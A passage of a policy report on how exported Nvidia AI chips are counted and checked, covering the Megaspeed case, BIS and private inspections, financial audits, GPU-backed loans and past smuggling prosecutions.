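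Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments had already defended their handling of Megaspeed in the joint statement of November 16. They said Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and made the on-site check that June, before Justice took the lead. They also said 17 defendants in six investigations had faced charges over semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration.

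The joint statement is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody pursued Megaspeed, since a criminal investigation would normally pass to the Department of Justice. It does not show what happened to the dozens of other cases. The charges against 17 people fit both accounts, because the FBI could have continued work that Commerce had dropped.

BIS also points to penalties of about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. These totals are weak evidence about new chip cases. The agency's largest settlement in 2025, $95 million, was with Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software and hardware. The inspector general reports that BIS cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close, so most of the 2025 penalties probably came from investigations that began well before that year.

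The Senate Banking Committee may soon learn more from Secretary Lutnick, since it has authorized a subpoena if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). If the allegations are true, more officers abroad would not have fixed the problem, because the cases stalled after the evidence reached Washington.

### More officers or private checkers

The best argument for more government officers is that they have powers and information that private inspectors lack. They can use intelligence reports, ask a host government for help and recommend that BIS cut off a company's supplies. They also do not depend on the seller for future work. The main argument against relying on them alone is the number BIS would need. The table uses Grunewald's rate of visits and compares the present pace of 147 checks a year per officer with visits ten times as long,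 which would allow an officer to open a full sample of servers at a site like the example:

| Chips abroad | Visits a year | Officers needed at the present pace | Officers needed for visits ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 840 | 6 | 57 |
| 10 million | 8,400 | 57 | 571 |

The largest figure is close to BIS's entire staff in 2024. It overstates the need, since many sites would be smaller than the example and officers could read most serial numbers with software. Even 57 officers would be about five times the present number, and they would have no time to check other goods.

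Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor methods in which private companies do much of the checking alongside BIS, including auditors that BIS would accredit, though no accreditation system exists yet. Private checkers can grow in number faster than a government agency can, but if a seller that wants the next sale pays them, they have the same kind of conflict of interest that GAO found among trade-promotion staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "No company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

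Private inspectors should do most of the routine counting, and BIS officers should repeat a random share of it without telling the inspectors which counts they will repeat. If officers repeated 59 counts and found no serious error, BIS could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the private counts were seriously wrong. Even if each repeat count took ten times as long as an ordinary check, 59 of them would occupy about four officers for a year. BIS could hire that many with a small part of its new funding, but it would also need staff in Washington to close the cases and act on the results.

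## Checks by chipmakers and server sellers: the Megaspeed case

BIS has not yet accredited any private inspectors, so the private companies that check on exported chips today are mainly the ones that sold them. Nvidia's best-known checks concern Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg traced at least 136,000 imported chips to Megaspeed and found that Nvidia's figures were about 50,000 lower. Nvidia has since said that it located substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and no violation has been publicly established.

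### Why sellers inspect their customers

A seller's liability for diversion depends on what it knew, but the law can treat it as knowing something nobody told it. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes BIS guidance that a seller risks being treated as if it had known when it sees a red flag, cannot explain it and ships anyway. If the seller deliberately avoided finding out, BIS may count that against it when setting a penalty.

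Suppose a company with two employees orders 10,000 accelerators and cannot say which building they will go into. A visit might resolve doubts about the order by showing the servers running, or it might confirm them, but either way the seller can show that it checked.

Sellers also have the shipment records, but Nvidia's are incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out that this is because Nvidia sells most of its data-center GPUs through intermediaries. Without the records of one large server builder, Nvidia's list of a customer's chips may be missing thousands.

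### Spot checks by Super Micro and Dell

In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China. According to the report, some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers they bought from Super Micro onto other servers before the company's inspectors came.

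Looking for repeated serial numbers will not catch a copied label if the original server is in China, where the inspectors never see it. If Super Micro kept its assembly records, it could look up which eight GPU modules it put in the server with that number. A different server with a copied label would contain different modules, so reading their serial numbers electronically would probably reveal the mismatch.

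These cases show that label checks can fail, but not how often customers copied labels. To estimate that, Super Micro and Dell would have had to visit a random sample of customers and publish the results.

### What Megaspeed imported

Megaspeed began in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Megaspeed rents computing power to customers that include the Chinese company Alibaba. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

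Whether Megaspeed followed the rules therefore depends on who owns it as well as where its chips are. The research group C4ADS (2026) describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. Grunewald cites a report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A physical count can show whether the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, but not who owns Megaspeed.

*The New York Times* published the first major investigation of Megaspeed in October 2025. It reported that the company had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Its reporters found only two employees at the Singapore office. Commerce Department officials were examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under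 U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating possible breaches of local law, Newsio reported.

In December 2025, Bloomberg published a much larger total, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the findings, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell GPUs, which Megaspeed could not lawfully send on to China.

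Customs records are useful because neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed compiled them, but counts based on them can be wrong. A server that went to Malaysia and later to Indonesia could appear twice, while a server that entered under another company's name might not appear at all. The records also don't show whether a server is still in the country where it arrived.

Bloomberg compared the imports with the data-center capacity Megaspeed had declared and found the capacity too small for them. In eight-chip servers, 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 machines, which could draw about 173 megawatts before cooling at the 10.2 kilowatts per server given earlier. A company with less power than that cannot run all those chips at full load, although it could be keeping some in storage.

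### A gap of about 50,000 chips

Published accounts differ on how a gap of 50,000 chips arose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 too low. Grunewald instead describes a late 2025 audit, requested by the US government, in which Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000.

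If Nvidia's list was too short, its inspectors could have found all 86,000 listed chips and truthfully reported that nothing was missing, because they never looked for the other 50,000. If the list was complete, the inspectors looked for those 50,000 chips and didn't find them.

Two details suggest that the list was too short. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, which would be a strange claim if the checks had come up 50,000 chips short. Nvidia's teams also saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs at the data centers, according to Crypto News Navigator. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models. Even with a few thousand Blackwells added, the total is well below 86,000, so that figure probably came from sales records rather than a physical count. This argument fails if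 "more than half" refers to money spent rather than the number of chips.

Timing could explain part of the gap. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. If Nvidia closed its list before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the 50,000 missing chips, leaving some 32,000 unexplained.

If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, Nvidia would have needed to check only seven, picked at random from a full list of serial numbers, to have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. With a list of only the 86,000 chips that were present, it would have found every chip it checked. Nvidia could have learned from customs records that its list was too short, but it would have needed the server builders' records to get the missing serial numbers.

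Nvidia could also have picked chips in the buildings it visited and checked whether they were on its list. If the other 50,000 chips were there, more than a third of the picks would have been unlisted. If every pick was on the list, those 50,000 were probably somewhere else.

### Warehouses and empty addresses

In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware. Stanciuc notes that Nvidia did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald.

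Megaspeed may have had tens of thousands of chips in storage. Data centers often wait for power, and customers may order chips early to secure a place in the queue. But this would have been expensive, because 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion at the average price in Bloomberg's figures (about $34,000 per chip), and chips in storage earn no rent.

Stored chips are also the hardest to test. If the 50,000 were in eight-chip servers, there would be 6,250 machines. Unpacking, connecting and testing each machine would take two hours by the earlier estimate, or 12,500 hours for all of them. Nvidia therefore more likely tested a sample or read the labels. Reading labels would not have caught replicas like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

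Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg. The discrepancy may have an ordinary explanation. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and installs them in rented data centers. An operator might know its tenant only by the affiliate's name, or the servers might have moved. Nvidia could clear this up by giving the tenant's name and the date for each visit.

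### What each visit is known to have counted

To judge a count, one needs to know how many chips the inspectors counted, which list they used, how they tested the chips and who chose the sample. For Megaspeed, most of these details are missing from the published accounts:

| Visit | Chips counted | List | Item test | Who chose the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS and Singaporean officials, June 2025 | Not reported | Not reported, though Commerce had requested Nvidia's sales records | Not reported | Not reported |
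| Nvidia's attempt to examine certain units, by June 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently Nvidia, but it met resistance |
| Nvidia's visits to data centers, 2025 | A few thousand Blackwells; total unclear | Possibly Nvidia's own count of about 86,000 sales | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nvidia's visits to more warehouses, by December 2025 | No number given | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
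| Malaysian trade ministry's routine visits | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

"Substantially all" is too vague to fill these gaps. If it means 99 percent of the 136,000 chips, 1,360 are still missing, almost twice the 760 H100s in the US rule of November 2026. If it means 95 percent, 6,800 are missing.

Nvidia could make a much more useful statement without naming any of Megaspeed's customers. For example, it could say that it drew 299 serial numbers at random from the server builders' records of all 136,000 chips, found all 299 chips and confirmed their identities by attestation. It could then say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent were missing.

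Malaysia's government has not vouched for the chips either. Its trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry was working with customs officials to find out whether the companies had re-exported any chips. Tan reports that the ministry's earlier visits to Speedmatrix's data centers were part of regular monitoring. An official on such a visit may check permits and confirm that the tenant exists without counting the chips.

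Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census will be more convincing if the law firm gets its list from the server builders and itself chooses which machines to open. If the firm starts from Megaspeed's own register, the list could again be too short.

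Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the US government has since added Speedmatrix to a trade blacklist, and that its landlord, DayOne, then cut ties with it. Blacklisting restricts a company's supplies but does not prove that the company smuggled chips.

### A server in Shanghai

An inspector can also test a count by starting from a chip found in the wrong place. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Soon afterward, the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had first gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

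Neither report proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but Gigabyte's statement shows how a seller's records can help investigators. If they have the server's serial number, Gigabyte can tell them who bought it, and they can ask whether anyone later recorded it as present in Malaysia. If an inspector recorded it there after it had left, either the count was wrong or someone had copied the number. Investigators could therefore discover a faulty inspection from a single server, though they could not tell from it how many other chips had gone.

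### The sales ban of June 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff met resistance when they tried to examine certain units. Some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes at the time. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list.

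This was a sensible response, because an inspector who cannot see the goods has not confirmed that they are there, and a seller that keeps shipping takes the risk described in the BIS guidance. The case also shows that sellers have leverage, since Megaspeed needed Nvidia's chips to grow.

Yet the 17,544 GB300 chips arrived five months after the ban. Nvidia says Commerce has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since then, but these could hardly explain so many chips. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45 percent discussed earlier, a fleet of 136,000 would need about 610 new chips a year. A more plausible explanation is that a server builder or reseller delivered machines containing chips that Nvidia had already sold. If so, a no-ship list at Nvidia is not enough unless every company further down the supply chain also applies it.

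In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not. That is consistent with the ban already being in place, because a company can stop sales that the law allows. But according to Stanciuc, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026. Other sellers could have taken that as a sign that it was a safe customer.

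Huang could not say whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about Megaspeed's resistance, but he promised the senators he would find out. BIS officers visited Megaspeed in the same month as the ban. They would have wanted to know that the company had kept Nvidia from examining some of its equipment, and which units.

### From "no evidence" to an admission

In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2025, after the *Times* investigation and five months after the ban, he again said that chips were not being diverted. On October 29, 2026, he told an interviewer that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

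Five weeks later, Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reports that Senator Warren cited the reports from Shanghai and said Huang had lied about counting every chip. The Shanghai reports cast doubt on his claim but do not disprove it, because nobody has publicly matched a chip in Shanghai to one that Nvidia counted.

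Huang made a narrower claim in his written testimony. He believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending chips on to China or was going to. Because this claim is about what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if a buyer had shipped every one of its servers to China, as long as Nvidia did not suspect it. Huang also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. According to Mollman and Feldman, the investigation includes affiliates of Megaspeed that Nvidia learned about from recent press reports, which is a further reason to doubt that its earlier list was complete.

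Nvidia has announced several changes:

- It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.
- The board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.
- The chief security officer will report directly to Huang.
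- Nvidia will apply the new US rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide, Martin reports.
- Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use its location software. Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly made this a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

A compliance chief who can take bad news to the board might have changed how Nvidia handled Megaspeed. But creating new posts and committees does not get chips counted, and the location software cannot find servers that are still in boxes. Nvidia would reassure outsiders more if it also published how it inspects large customers and what its inspectors find.

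### The conflict of interest

A seller that inspects its own customer may lose money if it finds a problem. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and a report of 50,000 missing chips would have put future sales at risk and contradicted Huang's public statements.

Export law discourages sellers from ignoring red flags, but a thorough count can give them the knowledge that would make the next sale illegal. A cautious seller, even one with honest staff, might therefore prefer a visit that shows it asked questions but is too limited to find much. Nobody has shown that Nvidia did this. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that insiders went much further and arranged for a friendly auditor.

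Sellers reply that they cannot police buyers they do not deal with. Huang told senators that the supply chain is "complicated and vast" and has leaks. He said identifying the final users was hard because "obviously they're not my customers". Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Nvidia also stopped supplying a very large buyer when an inspection went badly, which a company interested only in sales would not have done.

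This is a good argument against blaming Nvidia for every smuggled chip, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the Megaspeed counts, because Megaspeed was an official partner and Nvidia had sent people to its data centers. Nvidia could have asked the server builders for their shipment records, compared the total with customs data, and waited until the two matched before saying that everything was in place.

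### Auditors accredited by BIS

Having someone else count the chips could reduce the conflict. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors, who could inspect data centers, direct video walkthroughs and trace chips through shipping documents. The auditors could also review how well a seller investigated its customers before exporting. At Nvidia, an auditor might start by asking how Megaspeed gained partner approval within four days.

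Accredited auditors would also need better records than a seller's own list. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give auditors secure access to export filings, which would help them notice sales missing from that list. However, US filings may not cover servers built in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia. For those, auditors would need the server builders' records and the receiving country's import data.

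The proposal would work less well if sellers could choose their own auditors, because an auditor who wants more work from Nvidia has a reason to go easy on Nvidia's customers. The risk of losing accreditation would discourage this, but only if BIS repeated some of the counts. It would be safer for BIS to assign an auditor to each large customer and receive the report at the same time as the seller. Sellers could still pay the auditor a fee that does not depend on the result.

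Cost should not be a serious obstacle to audits. At Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million a year per million chips, auditing a fleet of 136,000 chips would cost about $340,000 a year. The estimate may be too low for thorough inspections, but even ten times as much a year would be less than 0.1 percent of the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed's hardware cost.

Getting into the building may be harder. A private auditor has no legal right to enter a data center in Malaysia, and the owner may worry about trade secrets. The sales contract can require the buyer to admit an accredited auditor at short notice, including to its warehouses, and let the seller stop deliveries if the buyer refuses. The same clause should bind anyone who resells the servers.

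In her letter, Warren asked whether the audit committee of Nvidia's board had used external auditors to evaluate the company's export compliance. Nvidia could hire external auditors now, without waiting for BIS to set up a program. Before visiting any buildings in the Megaspeed case, the auditors should compile a complete list of the serial numbers that every server builder shipped to Megaspeed and its affiliates, by asking each builder for its records.

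## Counts by financial auditors and lenders

Financial auditors examine the accounts of most large owners of AI chips every year, and lenders who have taken chips as security often have a right to visit. Neither group is looking for smuggled chips, and an auditor may be able to approve a data-center operator's accounts without seeing many of its chips.

### Inventory and fixed assets

An auditor's duties depend on why the company has the chips. A server maker such as Super Micro holds them for sale, so they are inventory. A data-center operator uses them for years, so they are fixed assets. Auditing standards have a special rule about attending inventory counts but no equivalent for fixed assets.

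PCAOB's *AS 2510* covers inventory in audits of US public companies. If a company determines its inventory solely by a full count around the balance-sheet date, the auditor ordinarily has to be present. If the company keeps good running records and regularly checks them against counts, the auditor can observe a count at another time, even after year-end. A company may also count only a statistical sample if the auditor is satisfied that this is about as reliable as a full count. In all these cases the auditor has to make or observe some physical counts, because testing the accounting records is not enough. PCAOB describes these requirements as some of the oldest in its standards and has a project to consider revising them.

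The international standard, ISA 501, requires auditors to attend the physical count when inventory is material. If attending is impracticable, they have to find other evidence or modify their opinion.

Two more standards, the PCAOB's AS 2315 and the international ISA 530, cover sampling. They apply to both kinds of asset, but neither requires the auditor to sample or sets a fixed sample size. Chip inspectors could borrow ISA 530's rule that a selected item counts as an error if the auditor cannot test it in any suitable way. Under that rule, an operator could not hide a missing server by saying it was too busy to open.

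| Standard | Chips held for sale | Chips in the operator's own data center |
|---|---|---|
| AS 2510 (US) | The auditor must make or observe some counts | Does not apply |
| ISA 501 (international) | The auditor must attend the count if inventory is material, unless impracticable | The inventory rule does not apply |
| AS 2315 and ISA 530 | Rules for any sample the auditor draws | The same rules |

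The inventory rule is of little use for tracing exported chips because it stops applying once the server maker sells them. Super Micro's auditors could have counted every server in its warehouses without learning what had happened to the ones it sold to Company-1.

### An error of 16,000 chips

Auditors look for errors that are material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common starting point for the threshold is 5 percent of annual profit before tax. For a company that earns $10 billion before tax, that is $500 million, or 16,000 H100s at the price used earlier. If all 10,000 chips at the example site were missing, the error would still be below the threshold.

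A given dollar amount on the books represents more chips as they age, because accounts record equipment at cost minus depreciation. If a company writes off its chips evenly over six years, a three-year-old chip is recorded at half its cost, and $500 million in book value represents 32,000 of them. A fully depreciated chip could disappear without changing the company's total assets, although it might still be able to train a model.

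Auditors normally plan their tests around a lower figure than this, to allow for errors they miss. They also can't ignore an error just because it is small. Under guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a small misstatement may be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. An auditor who discovered smuggling would therefore have to take it seriously, but would not normally choose a sample large enough to find it.

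Suppose the same company owns $50 billion of equipment, so $500 million is 1 percent of the total. An auditor relying only on a sample, with costlier items more likely to be picked, would need about 300 picks for a 95 percent chance of catching a $500 million error. Only about two of those picks would be at the example site. If 1,000 of the site's chips were missing, the auditor would have about a 17 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

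A clean audit opinion is weak evidence that 10,000 chips are at a named site, because it covers the accounts as a whole and does not list the buildings the auditor visited. It would be much better evidence if the company owned only that site. If the auditor then set materiality at 1 percent of total assets, a common starting point, an error of about 100 chips would be material. Anyone relying on an audit should ask for the accounts of the smallest company that owns the chips, not those of its parent.

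### How auditors test equipment in use

PastPaperHero, a study guide for accountancy students, lists the usual tests of fixed assets: inspecting them, checking purchases against documents, reviewing disposals, recalculating depreciation and confirming ownership. At the example site, an auditor would start with last year's total, add this year's purchases and subtract disposals. For a sample of purchases, the auditor would compare each invoice with the order, delivery record and payment.

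These documents are good evidence that the operator bought the servers, but not that it still has them. The 30 servers the operator moved to another of its sites would not appear as disposals, since it still owned them. Neither would servers it had secretly sent to China. An auditor might notice an unexplained payment from the buyer, but only if the money went through the operator's own accounts.

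The auditor can also select some items from the accounting register and look for them in the data center, but usually checks their identity only weakly, such as by comparing a server's tag with the register. The register may not be detailed enough for a serial-number check, because a company can record a server, a rack or a whole delivery as one asset. Replacing a GPU would then not change the register.

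If the servers are in a rented (colocation) data center, the auditor can ask the landlord to confirm that they are there. The auditor and landlord should correspond directly, so that the operator cannot alter the request or the reply. The landlord knows how many racks the operator rents and how much electricity they use, but may never have seen inside them. The electricity figure is more useful than the rack count, because the auditor can compare it with what the listed servers should draw.

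Auditors can also check rental income, because missing chips cannot be rented out. They can compare the number of chips with what customers paid for, preferably using confirmations from the customers.

### What a loan agreement says about the chips

Lenders have more reason than auditors to care about particular chips, and they now lend billions of dollars against them. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026 in what Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) calls the first investment-grade financing of its kind. In August it arranged another $2.6 billion. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), that loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. The law firm, which advised CoreWeave, sees the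 longer term as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for GPUs. The lenders will also depend more on the chips themselves once the contracts run out.

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan in May shows what such lenders ask for. The borrower, a subsidiary set up for the purpose, receives the money in installments as it acquires equipment.

| Subject | What the agreement requires | What it leaves open |
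|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Numbers of the racks within 60 days of each borrowing; reasonable efforts to pass on a list of individual GPUs if the borrower receives one | Which chips are in the racks after repairs |
| Location | Delivery to the data center, or to an easily accessible place nearby, and power in the relevant halls before the lenders pay for the servers | Where the servers are later |
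| Inspection | Visual inspection by people the lenders' agent chooses, with reasonable notice; the borrower normally pays for one visit a year | Whether visitors may open servers or test chips |
| Landlord's consent | The borrower has to try to get landlords to sign access agreements, generally within 120 days | What happens if a landlord refuses |
| Losses | Notice of any loss above $80 million | Smaller losses, unless they are material for another reason |
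| Sales | No sale or transfer of GPU servers outside the borrowing group, with narrow exceptions | How the lenders would find out |

The rack serial numbers are a weak basis for a count. A rack keeps its number when someone removes the trays, so a visitor could match every number on the list while thousands of GPUs were missing. The $80 million threshold is also high. *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, by lesbarclays, gives a price of $35,000 to $40,000 for a new GPU, so the threshold equals 2,000 to 2,300 chips.

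The borrower's main duties and prohibitions include no specific limit on moving servers between buildings, although a separate collateral agreement may add one. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, reports that creditors fear SpaceX could send the chips into orbit, where they could not repossess them. The lease may contain no written promise to keep the chips on Earth.

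Audited accounts may not help CoreWeave's lenders much either. The agreement requires accounts for both the borrowing subsidiary and its parent, but lets the subsidiary use the parent's accounts in place of its own. The materiality threshold for the parent's accounts is likely to be much higher.

Under the agreement, the lender's best evidence that the chips work may come from customers. Before some of the later installments, the borrower may have to show that the customer has accepted the GPU clusters in writing. A customer that needs the computing power is unlikely to accept replicas and will probably complain if the machines later stop working. But its acceptance does not identify the chips, so the lender still needs serial numbers to know which ones it could seize.

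### Why a lender can tolerate missing chips

A lender usually lends less than the chips are worth, so it can still recover its money if some are missing. In an example by lesbarclays, 1,000 GPUs cost $40 million new but would bring $20 million in an orderly sale. A lender that advances 60 percent of the sale value lends $12 million. If 400 of the chips were missing, the other 600 would still cover the loan.

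If the same proportions applied to the example site, the lender could tolerate 4,000 missing chips. Six random checks would give it about a 95 percent chance of detecting a shortfall that large. An export-control official would need 38 checks for the same chance of detecting a loss of 760. A careful lender would want more than six, since the margin also has to cover falling chip prices. But an inspection that is adequate for the loan could still miss a large diversion.

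Some loans are secured by few enough chips to check every one. *Crucible Capital Draws $26.8M Loan from USD.AI* (2026) describes a loan secured by 576 GPUs in 72 servers in Washington State. At half an hour per server, one team could open all of them in 36 hours.

### Missing and twice-pledged collateral

There seems to be no published case of a lender finding that GPUs it had taken as security were missing or also pledged to someone else. This is only slightly reassuring, because lending on this scale is new and lenders often discover such problems only after a borrower fails.

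That has happened with other kinds of collateral. When the British property lender Market Financial Solutions collapsed in February 2026, it faced allegations of pledging the same assets for different loans. According to Manatt's *MFS's Collapse Refuels Double-Pledging Concerns Within the Private Credit Industry*, it had borrowed about £1.16 billion and had a collateral shortfall of around £930 million. Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC has made similar allegations about a bankrupt American car lender. The SEC also alleges that the defendants used a fictitious entity to make fake payments on bad loans, so income is not always reliable evidence that an asset is sound.

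The Bank for International Settlements, which is unrelated to the export-control agency BIS, has warned of a similar danger in AI financing. Fortune (2026) quotes the bank on "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times" in deals whose terms companies rarely disclose in detail.

Lenders in the United States protect themselves by filing a public notice of their claim and searching for earlier ones. CoreWeave's agreement requires both. But these notices are generally indexed by the borrower's name, not by serial number. If two subsidiaries of one operator each pledged the same 1,250 servers, a search under one name might not reveal the other loan. Lenders could catch this by giving the serial numbers of their collateral to a neutral party that reported only duplicates. They would need to include the numbers of the GPUs as well as the racks, in case someone had moved trays between racks.

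### The rack in Shanghai

In one known case, the collateral was present but should not have been. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the server in Shanghai that Gigabyte traced to Malaysia was a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, and that a Chinese company called Shuoyao had pledged it for a loan of about $14 million. The loan probably had other security, since 72 such chips would cost about $3.2 million at the import prices reported for Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

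*The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Gigabyte confirmed the rack's serial numbers and dated the shipment to late 2025. It also traces the loans' two lenders to the Shanghai government.

These lenders may have had what the borrower promised them, a genuine rack at the stated address. The rack would have passed a lender's count, which checks whether the collateral exists, not whether it entered the country lawfully. But the loan also produced documents linking the rack to a company in Shanghai, which a smuggler would normally want to avoid.

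### What export and treaty inspectors could reuse

Loan records are especially useful to inspectors because a borrower has a reason to list as many chips as possible, while a government or company hiding computing power from a treaty inspector has a reason to list fewer. If an operator declared 8,000 chips to the inspector but had pledged 10,000 at the same site to a lender, at least one of the lists would be wrong. Export-control officials could also compare the serial numbers in a loan file with the seller's shipment record, although matching lists would not show that the chips were still at the site.

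Audit files could supply invoices, landlords' confirmations and the results of any floor checks. Outsiders rarely see these files, because professional rules generally forbid auditors to disclose client information unless the client permits it or the law requires it. Loan files are private too. The public copy of CoreWeave's agreement omits the data-center locations and the names of customers and of the companies that might supply lists of GPU serial numbers. A US agency may be able to demand such records in the United States, but it would often need another government's help to get them abroad.

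A simpler way around this is to hire an accounting firm for a separate agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the firm carries out specified checks and reports what it found, without giving an opinion on the accounts. For the example site, the firm could be instructed to get the seller's list, draw 294 serial numbers at random, request attestation from those chips and report every failure, with no materiality threshold. The operator would agree in advance that the report could go to its lender and to BIS, and BIS could make that agreement a condition of the export license.

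## How other smuggling cases came to light

No count or serial-number check is known to have started any of the other main chip-smuggling cases since 2023. Of eight such cases, customs officers exposed one by inspecting a shipment, an anonymous tip exposed another, and a seller's compliance controls blocked a third before any chips left. It is unclear how investigators first learned of the other five. These cases provide little evidence about how well counts work, because there is no sign that anyone tried one in most of them.

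### Front companies in the United States

On November 20, 2025, the US Department of Justice (2025) announced charges against two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. According to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), prosecutors allege that the group used a fake real-estate company in Tampa, Florida, as a front and sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments. *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* (FOX 13 News) reports that the chips allegedly went to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand. A visit to those companies would probably have exposed the scheme, since they had no evident use for the chips.

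The smuggling network made public on December 8, 2025, centered on Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the network shipped H100s and H200s labeled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". An officer who opened a box labeled "adapter modules" would have seen that the label was false. "Computer servers" is vague enough that the officer would also have had to identify the chips and ask for the export license.

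The government's $160 million figure for this case includes both attempted and completed exports. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 chips probably reached China. At the average price reported for Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips, so most of the chips included in the government's figure may never have reached China.

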